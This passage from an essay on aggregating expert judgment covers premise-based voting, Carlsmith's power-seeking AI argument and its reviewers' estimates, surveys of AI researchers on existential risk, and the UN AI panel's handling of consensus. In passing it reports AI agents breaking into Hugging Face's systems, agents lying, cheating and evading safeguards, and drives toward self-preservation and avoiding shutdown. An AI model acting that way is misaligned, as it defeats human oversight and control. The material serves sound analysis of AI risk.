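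Their main result is that premise-based voting is the best "unbiased" rule for getting every premise right, if experts do better than a coin toss and judge independently. A rule is unbiased if the group's answer on a premise reverses whenever everyone reverses their answer on it. Such a rule is equally accurate whichever premises are true, so one can find the best rule by assuming that every combination of true and false premises is equally likely. The best guess is then the combination the votes support most, which is the majority's answer on each premise.

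This is a good argument for voting on reasons, but the model leaves out Expert 2's trial because its experts know about the conclusion only through the premises. It also assumes that every expert judges every premise, though a radiologist, for example, may have nothing useful to say about treatment. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* notes this limitation in this line of research.

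Premise-based voting has two further problems in practice. An expert who opposes the conclusion can vote against a premise they actually believe, to stop the panel from accepting both premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz observe that conclusion-based voting gives no such opportunity. The premise-based answer can also depend on how finely the question is divided. Suppose one expert thinks only a scan finds tumors early, another thinks only a blood test does, and a third thinks neither does. If the panel votes on each method separately, it rejects both and concludes that nothing finds tumors early. If it votes instead on whether at least one method works, the answer is yes by two to one.

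### Which procedure people prefer

In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, Bonnefon presented a similar conflict to 1,092 people. Seven administrators had to decide whether an employee was suitable for a job that required someone young and trilingual. Four thought the employee was young, four thought the employee was trilingual, and only two thought the employee was both. Participants read about both procedures and said which they preferred.

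Between 35% and 52% of participants preferred voting on each criterion, depending on the version of the story. Participants generally found a single vote on the whole profile simpler, and those who did were more likely to prefer it. Voting on each criterion, which gave the employee the job, was more popular when everyone wanted the job than when nobody did. It was also somewhat more popular when the second criterion was long experience managing a team, which young people rarely have. Bonnefon suggests that people who expect few candidates to meet both requirements are more willing to settle for one who wins a majority on each.

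*Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009) describes a later experiment in which 260 people saw the same pattern of votes twice. When first asked whether an employee was "competent and motivated", 61% followed the separate votes and said yes. When then asked whether an employee was "incompetent and unmotivated", 45% followed the separate votes. Many had changed procedure even though the two problems had the same structure. In a second experiment, which used "or" in place of "and", people again leaned toward whichever procedure was more favorable to the employee.

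Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely. The participants might also have had a sensible reason to switch. Wrongly calling someone incompetent may seem worse than wrongly calling someone competent, and the procedures differ in which mistake they produce more often. A ministry could reason the same way about a test that is cheap to offer and harmful to withhold. But a panel that chooses its procedure after seeing the votes is in effect choosing its answer, so the chair should settle the procedure before the vote.

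Asking about reasons may also make a decision easier to accept. Bonnefon cites an experiment by Tatsuya Kameda in which people whose own verdict had lost agreed more with the group's verdict if the group had discussed the case element by element.

### Papers with many authors

Co-authors face the same problem whenever they disagree about what their paper should say. Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, recommend a majority vote on each claim. They distinguish what a group should write from what it believes, and argue that recent objections to using voting theory in science apply only to group belief.

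The recommendation fits Dang and Bright's view that scientists needn't believe everything they publish. Under this rule, a long paper might have few authors who accept all of it. If an author has an independent 80% chance of accepting each of twenty claims, the chance of accepting all twenty is about 1%. The rule also allows the contradiction in the screening example, since the authors could vote to assert P, assert Q and deny "P and Q".

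Such a contradiction is less serious in a paper than in advice to a ministry, and if it fell between two adjacent sentences, the authors would probably return to their discussion. A contradiction spread over forty pages is more worrying, because each sentence would have majority support and everyone might miss the conflict. Publishing the votes would help readers find it. *Judgment Aggregation in Science* (Bright, Dang and Heesen 2014), an earlier version of the paper, found little evidence about how co-authors decide. The existing evidence suggests that they don't follow the most plausible advice from voting theory.

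### Averaging probabilities

Experts who give probabilities instead of votes can run into a similar conflict. Suppose one expert puts the chance of P at 0.9, and the chance of Q if P is true at 0.1. Another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each multiplies the two numbers and puts the conclusion at 0.09, so they agree. But if the chair averages their answers on each premise, both averages are 0.5, and multiplying them gives the panel a probability of 0.25, nearly three times as high as either expert's.

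This happens because each expert strongly doubts a different premise, and averaging dilutes both doubts. In general, the average of the experts' products equals the product of their averages plus the covariance of their answers, which measures whether experts who rate one premise highly also tend to rate the other highly. Here the covariance is −0.16, and 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The error goes the other way if one expert gives both premises 0.9 and the other gives both 0.1. Their conclusions are then 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41, while the averaged premises still give 0.25.

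The simple average also mishandles the condition "if P is true". If the chair trusts the two experts equally at first, learning that P is true should shift that trust to nine to one in favor of the first expert, who gave P a probability of 0.9 while the second gave it only 0.1. The chance of Q if P is true is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. Multiplying this by 0.5, the average probability of P, gives 0.09 again.

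Still, 0.09 isn't always the best answer. If the first expert specializes in scanning and the second in treatment, the chair might take each premise from its specialist and arrive at 0.81. If their specialties are reversed, the same method gives 0.01. The experts' overall numbers would be the same in both cases, so the chair would need to know their answers on the premises and their expertise to tell the cases apart.

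### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022; first circulated as a draft in 2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used six premises to estimate the risk that AI systems will seize power from humanity by 2070. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. The first concerns systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists scientific research, political strategy and persuasion among these tasks.

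Open Philanthropy asked for reviews and published twelve that included probabilities. Nine of them included a probability for every premise. In 2023 it also published the median answers of a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. The table shows these figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Mean of nine reviewers | Median of nine reviewers | Superforecasters, 2023 |
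|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 62% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 52% | 65% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 58% | 63% | 25% |
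| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 53% | 50% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 84% | 90% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | 5% | 5.6% | 9.6% | 0.2% |

One can also multiply each reviewer's six numbers first, then combine the nine results. These range from about 0.00002% to 44%, with a mean of 11.2% and a median of 3.5%.

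| | Combine each premise, then multiply | Multiply for each reviewer, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Using means | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Using medians | 9.6% | 3.5% |

If we use means, the risk calculated from the average answer to each premise is half the average of the individual results. That average is 11.2%, and about eight of those points come from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who gave high numbers on almost everything and whose results were 44% and 30%. Averaging each premise separately mixes their high answers with other people's lower ones before the premises are combined.

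The median answers on the premises imply a risk nearly three times as high as the median of the final estimates. Most of the nine put the risk at 3.5% or less, but often because they doubted different premises. Ben Garfinkel gave a 15% chance that safe systems would be difficult to build. An anonymous software engineer gave that premise 80%, but put the chance of enormous damage at only 10%. The median answer on each premise hides such doubts, much as the majorities for P and Q hid the specialists' objections.

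The theorem in favor of voting on premises can't settle which figure to use. It assumes that each expert's judgments on different premises are independent, which won't hold for people who are generally worried or relaxed about AI. It also applies only to yes-or-no votes, not probabilities. Someone who gives each of six premises a 70% chance should put the conclusion at only 12%, so an expert can consistently think every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely.

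Some reviewers objected to multiplying six numbers at all. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He and Nate Soares worried that a long chain of premises pushes estimates down. People may forget to assume the earlier premises are true when judging later ones, or may avoid numbers close to 100%. Someone who never goes above 90% on any of six premises can't get an overall estimate above 53%.

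In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number much too low. He multiplied the probabilities of three stages, 85%, 95% and 95%, to get about 77%. He also thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. If survival required six things with a 70% chance each, its probability would be 12%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 88%. Choosing which outcome to divide into stages can therefore matter more than any single premise.

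The superforecasters' group estimate also depended on how it was calculated. Multiplying their median answers on the premises gives 0.2%, but their median answer to the overall question was 1%.

These figures are past opinions. Most of the nine reviewers wrote before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and their doubts about how soon advanced AI would arrive have probably held up worst. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022. The superforecasters' lower figures changed his view only somewhat, partly because he didn't find their written arguments persuasive. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining the AI company to help design the character of its Claude models.

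The individual answers are still more useful than any of the combined figures. The nine reviewers' estimates ranged from 50% to 98% on whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but from 0.1% to 80% on the difficulty of building safe systems and from 0.5% to 95% on whether damage would grow into disempowerment. Evidence on the last two premises could have changed the reviewers' conclusions far more than another debate about their overall estimates.

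## How far AI researchers agree about AI risk

One grant-maker asked Carlsmith's nine reviewers to write, so their estimates can't show what AI researchers in general think. Surveys of larger groups seem to contradict one another. In one, 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI, while in another, AI safety leaders gave a median 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100.

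### What the surveys asked

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 researchers by a team at University College London. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They avoided asking for the probability of a catastrophe because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

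*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports on 3,718 answers that the team sorted by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, with similar shares in universities and industry. The team counted three related worries separately: alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want (4.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Other surveys treat permanent disempowerment as an existential risk. Adding all three would raise the figure to at most 10%, which is still a small minority. The answers are fairly old, though, since Tech Brew (2025) covered the first results in April 2025.

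The 25% figure comes from a February 2026 summit on existential risk, whose organizers published the answers of 59 attendees. Half of the estimates were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, not only AI.

An older survey gives a figure in between. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, one of about 20,000 people invited, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took a "doomer" perspective. If many others declined for that reason, the survey overstates the field's concern.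 Among respondents, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent probabilities, which a panel of AI experts and superforecasters gave in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

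In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

| Who answered | What they gave an opinion on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 authors of AI papers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Half said 5% or more |
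| Over 4,000 AI researchers, by April 2025 | Their biggest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | Chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI researchers, reported November 2026 | Slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development | More than half in favor |

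### Why the figures conflict less than they seem to

The 3% is a share of people, while the 25% is a probability. A single group of researchers could give most of the answers in the table. Suppose 1,000 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%. Of these, 970 might name fraud or job losses as their main worry, because they consider those almost certain, and 30 might name extinction. In the same group, 550 might want to slow AI development, many of them because of fraud or job losses.

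The safety leaders' median of 25% is probably much higher than most researchers would give. People who think a risk is tiny rarely build a career on it, so this median isn't good evidence of what the whole field believes. The safety leaders could still be right, since people who have studied a risk for years may also understand it best.

The form of the question can also change the answer greatly. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". Experts' answers may depend less on the question's form, but few experts have any practice in estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

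Even the word "catastrophe" means different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in several rounds and could revise their views after seeing the group's. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe within five years. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an expert could agree with that judgment and still think extinction almost impossible.

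Some of the disagreement between expert groups does look real. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a similar or smaller harm, a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts' median answers imply only about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The 18 risks surely overlap, and losses can build up without any single event, but these two factors may not explain the whole gap.

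### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the causes of the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers. The 111 experts who took part rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew several technical terms.

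Opinions fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to act more like an agent and to develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

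| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| We can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

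The shares of experts who agreed with the first and third statements add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a risk deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it, even though the two statements sound like opposite positions.

Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. About 49% answered "eventually, but not soon" or "never". The November 2026 majority for slowing or stopping may therefore be less of a change than it seems, although the two questions differ.

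Many of the experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety. Of Field's experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. A robot that fetches coffee and a program that trades shares would both fail at their tasks if someone turned them off. Similarly, 58% had at most heard the name of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

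The experts who knew these terms tended to worry more. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be part of the explanation, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. The worry could also come first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly recruited through the fellowship program that supported the study. They would know the terms and be worried whether or not one caused the other.

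Field also had each participant read a short article, which in most cases warned about the dangers of advanced technology. The participants' opinions barely changed. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer one.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists in relevant fields. Nine of the 11 "skeptics" were superforecasters and the other two were specialists. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

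The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would most change their minds, and focused on those that events would settle by 2030. One strong candidate was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that such a demonstration would make them worry more. If nobody had found these abilities by 2030, the concerned group would worry less. Yet learning the answer to one of the best questions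 would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, partly because confident people expect future evidence to support them.

The two groups' headline numbers understate how much they agreed. Both gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The skeptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. They disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would change the world. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents when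 humans arrived.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament with a similar result. Specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without either side materially moving the other. Scholars in other fields can be stubborn too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. The institute picked people because they disagreed strongly, so more typical experts might be easier to persuade.

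According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up on some of the tournament's short-term forecasts showed that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. This should probably raise the skeptics' estimates of extinction risk this century, since they had been relying on slow change. It doesn't settle the dispute over extinction, because even the skeptics expected very capable AI eventually.

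### Which claims pass the tests

An outsider can test each claim separately for a knowledge-based consensus, using the conditions described earlier. Miller's conditions are shared terms, apparently converging evidence and a diverse group of experts. Condorcet's theorem also requires the experts to judge independently.

| Claim | Shared terms | Converging evidence | Diverse experts | Independent judgment |
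|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current safeguards have serious limits | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AI will probably cause a major harm event by 2050 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Only loosely | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| The chance of extinction is high, or is negligible | No | No | Partly | Doubtful |

The first claim has the widest agreement, partly because it is easy to check. One repeatable failure shows that a safeguard has limits, whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence. Summit attendees broadly agreed that current safety frameworks and tests are necessary but insufficient. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI could outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Anthropic also voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which it would have had less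 reason to do if it fully trusted its safeguards.

These are mostly people who were already worried, but the superforecasters' answers suggest that more skeptical people agree. In 2026 the median superforecaster on the institute's panel saw a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median expert saw a 62% chance. Nobody who expected safeguards to hold would give such numbers. Dellsén's argument about disagreement on nearby questions also applies here. Forecasters who differ so sharply over extinction are evidently not just following one another, so their agreement on a lesser danger is stronger evidence. Still, "serious limits" is a modest claim, and people who accept it can disagree about whether better engineering will remove those limits.

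The claim about a major harm event is the most clearly defined of the four. But the two medians show only that the groups' midpoints are similar. Dellsén's definition of a shared degree of confidence requires most individuals to give similar probabilities, and a group with a median of 62% could include many people at 20% and many at 95%.

In Field's survey, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and in a 2023 survey, 70% wanted safety research to have more priority. These results suggest broad agreement, but only about what deserves attention, and a researcher could take "catastrophic risks" to mean cyberattacks as easily as extinction.

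The probability of extinction fails the first test. One of the 59 safety leaders wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The evidence doesn't converge either. The concerned forecasters rely more on theoretical arguments, while the skeptics rely more on how slowly the world has changed in the past. Like the experts in the Bendectin cases, they disagree about which kind of evidence should count for more.

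Diversity and independence are also in doubt. The institute found its concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk. Critics of the summit survey objected that the organizers had partly chosen people who shared an outlook and had circulated influential memos beforehand. An organizer accepted that some attendees had read the memos before answering but thought the effect was small. If the errors of the 59 had a correlation of 0.3, the formula for averaging estimates implies that their average would be only about as accurate as that of three independent experts. The same worry applies to superforecasters, who all tend to start from how often something has happened in the past.

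Public warnings raise the problem again. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that several prominent figures backed one researcher's warning in September 2026. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Each may have reached that view alone and waited for a moment to say so, or the first warning may have swayed some of them. Counting the warnings can't show which happened. Private estimates collected before and after the first warning would help to distinguish the two.

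## Should assessments of AI risk aim for consensus?

Governments rely on expert bodies to assess the evidence on AI risk because they can't survey researchers every time one issues a warning. The newest is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. Desmarais (2026) reports that the Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

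The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, without recommending policies. Its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on July 1, four months after the panel first met. A disclaimer describes the report's contents as "a broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. It doesn't give the share of members that counts as a consensus or identify any points that members rejected.

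### Which disagreements the panel recorded

The report does describe several disputes.

| Question | Rival answers in the report | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How much will AI raise economic output? | Anything from under 1% more productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output | Different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work |
| Does AI cost jobs? | A relative fall of about 15% among young Americans in exposed occupations, but almost no effect in Denmark | Different institutions |
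| Has AI interfered with recent elections? | Some experts think so and others contest it | None, beyond noting that each case is complicated |

The explanations are the weakest part. The American jobs figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, so age or method might account for some of the difference from Denmark. On output, a footnote cites a large survey in which most of the disagreement remained when experts considered the same scenario for AI progress, because they differed about how the economy would absorb AI. But at a United Nations press briefing on the day of publication, Bengio said economists typically disagree because they imagine different futures for the technology. Better forecasts of AI progress would bring economists together if he is right, but most of their disagreement would remain if the survey is right.

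The panel's report is also inconsistent about elections. It mentions "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but later describes experts as divided over whether such cases involved AI-enabled interference at all.

The report records no dispute about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The members write that this risk "grows significantly" as AI agents act more independently, and that current oversight can't manage it adequately. Their list of evidence gaps covers economics, jobs, biological weapons and the environment, but not the chance of losing control. The surveys described earlier found that expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ enormously, and a minister who read only this report would not know that.

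### The charge of smoothing over disagreement

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the report, accuses the panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate. It calls on the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its records of deliberation, and the competing views on contested questions with the basis for each. It also calls for each member's financial interests to be made public and for a firewall between the panel and its UN secretariat.

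They slightly misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members reject something. The actual wording is compatible with 39 members accepting everything, but also with only a bare majority supporting some sentences, so the criticism still holds.

Tucker and colleagues also complain, less convincingly, that the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covered existing harms and inequalities in much less depth. Only two of the eight headings under which the panel sets out its main evidence are mainly about advancing capabilities and the control of agents. Most of the others concern inequality, concentrated power, misinformation and human rights.

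At the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) on June 19, before the report came out, diplomats from the European Union and Britain asked how the panel dealt with disagreement. Ressa replied that any member could challenge wording or register that they couldn't support it, and that "dissent stays visible". The published report contains no minority note and names no dissenter, though dissent may have stayed visible to the other members.

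Ressa also acknowledged that consensus "has a cost". When 40 people must agree, they "build toward the center", so readers should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But a consensus report can also overstate some members' concern. Suppose three members put the chance of a serious loss of control at 1%, 10% and 40%, and settle on wording that suits 10%. That wording understates the concern of the most worried member and overstates that of the least worried. At the July briefing, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", which is also hard to reconcile with a disclaimer that members need not agree with all of it.

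### What members said in September

In September 2026 the panel published a brief about an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the brief. The panel's default interpretation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The members distinguished what had happened from what might follow, and they neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

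New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports how panel members responded, on the day the brief came out, to a question about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected to a debate with only two positions, that killer robots are coming or that nothing much matters. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolation.

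A chair of the panel told reporters about a disagreement that the July report had left out. The remarks don't show how far apart the members are, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% could dislike apocalyptic language as much as someone who puts it at 0.1%.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that describes this dispute more openly. Its first full edition, in January 2025, said that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. The 2026 edition again presents expert opinion as divided. A minister reading either edition would learn that experts hold a range of views, but not how many hold each one.

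The UN panel's assessment isn't independent of the Safety Report. Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on the report's synthesis of the risks. Where the two agree, a government shouldn't count the panel's finding as separate confirmation of the report's.

### The case for building consensus

In *Science and speculation* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares science to a court. Judges exclude hearsay even when it is good evidence, and scientists refuse to rely on some arguments that a perfectly rational person would take into account. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra thinks scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus.

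These norms give science evidence strong enough to persuade people whose initial views are far apart. Suppose one person thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true and another thinks 50%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true moves them to 9% and 91%, so they still disagree. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely moves them to 91% and 99.9%.

Cotra therefore has some sympathy for an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Cotra strongly disagrees with them about the risk itself, but expects that if governments stopped asking for scientific evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules.

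Cotra also thinks these norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI is changing faster than scientists can study it. But agreement may speed up too. Researchers have already seen thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards, and with each new model, more researchers take catastrophic risks seriously. Cotra thinks a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards could still form in time.

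This is plausible for claims about what current agents do, but less so for the forecasts that divide experts. Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who expects engineers to fix the faults one by one would both have predicted that today's agents sometimes cheat, so more examples would barely change either one's mind. Evidence about whether the fixes keep working as agents become more capable would be more useful, but it will accumulate more slowly.

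Consensus also has a practical use, whether or not it is the fastest way to the truth. Countries can't easily write common rules if each relies on different experts. At the July briefing, Ressa argued that a report without policy recommendations was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. A report full of rival opinions might be less usable, since each government could quote the experts it already liked.

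### The case for keeping rival views

Evidence on AI goes out of date quickly, which is one argument for keeping rival views. Cotra gives an example from METR. In an experiment with early 2025 tools, programmers were a little slower when they used AI. When METR's researchers tried to study late 2025 tools, the experiment broke down because some participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. A panel that had agreed in mid-2025 that AI slows programmers down would soon have had to start again, which would have been easier if some members had continued to defend the opposing view.

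Agreement among experts also counts for less when they share funding and data, because they are less independent. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points out that companies pay for much AI research, which skews it toward commercial uses and away from effects on society. Oweke, who negotiated over the panel for 134 developing countries, adds that four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports links between the panel and donors who financed leading AI companies. None of this proves that any finding is wrong.

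The strongest reason is that the field already has two well-developed research programs that make different predictions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. They think people can stay in control by fairly ordinary means. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month, describes AI systems taking over AI research and far surpassing humans within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the two reviewers who gave Carlsmith's argument such high probabilities, helped write it.

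The UN report contains evidence for each side. Factories had electricity for decades before it clearly raised their productivity, and economists have so far found only mixed effects of AI on jobs. These facts fit *AI as Normal Technology*. But the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and AI reportedly writes 75% of AI developers' new code. These facts fit *AI 2027* better. A panel required to adopt one account would have to explain away part of its own evidence.

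Later in 2025, members of the two camps published a joint statement of common ground. They agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, and that governments should build the capacity to monitor the industry. They also agreed that if AI able to do nearly all human work arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology, but they still disagreed about how soon to expect it. The statement is partly a meta-consensus because it identifies the question on which their forecasts depend.

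The statement weakens the claim that people must share a forecast to agree on rules. Both camps could support audits and incident reports, one because they would expose ordinary faults and the other because they might reveal that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The camps would find it much harder to agree on a rule that makes sense only if one forecast is right, such as a long halt to training.

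### What each view would have the panel do

Suppose 28 of the 40 members think it is likely that, if developers keep training AI agents as they do now, people will be unable to reliably stop the most capable ones. The other 12 don't think this is likely.

Oreskes and Anderson trust expert agreement under suitable conditions, and the panel meets those conditions, at best, for a weaker claim than the forecast. It could report a consensus that current agents sometimes break safety instructions and that nobody can yet guarantee they won't, then add that experts have no consensus on the forecast. Oreskes would also ask how thoroughly other scientists had vetted the finding. In June Bengio said the panel might later set up a system for consulting outside experts, and Oweke notes that its short briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports. On this view, even a vote of 40 to 0 would not yet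 deserve the trust people place in climate science.

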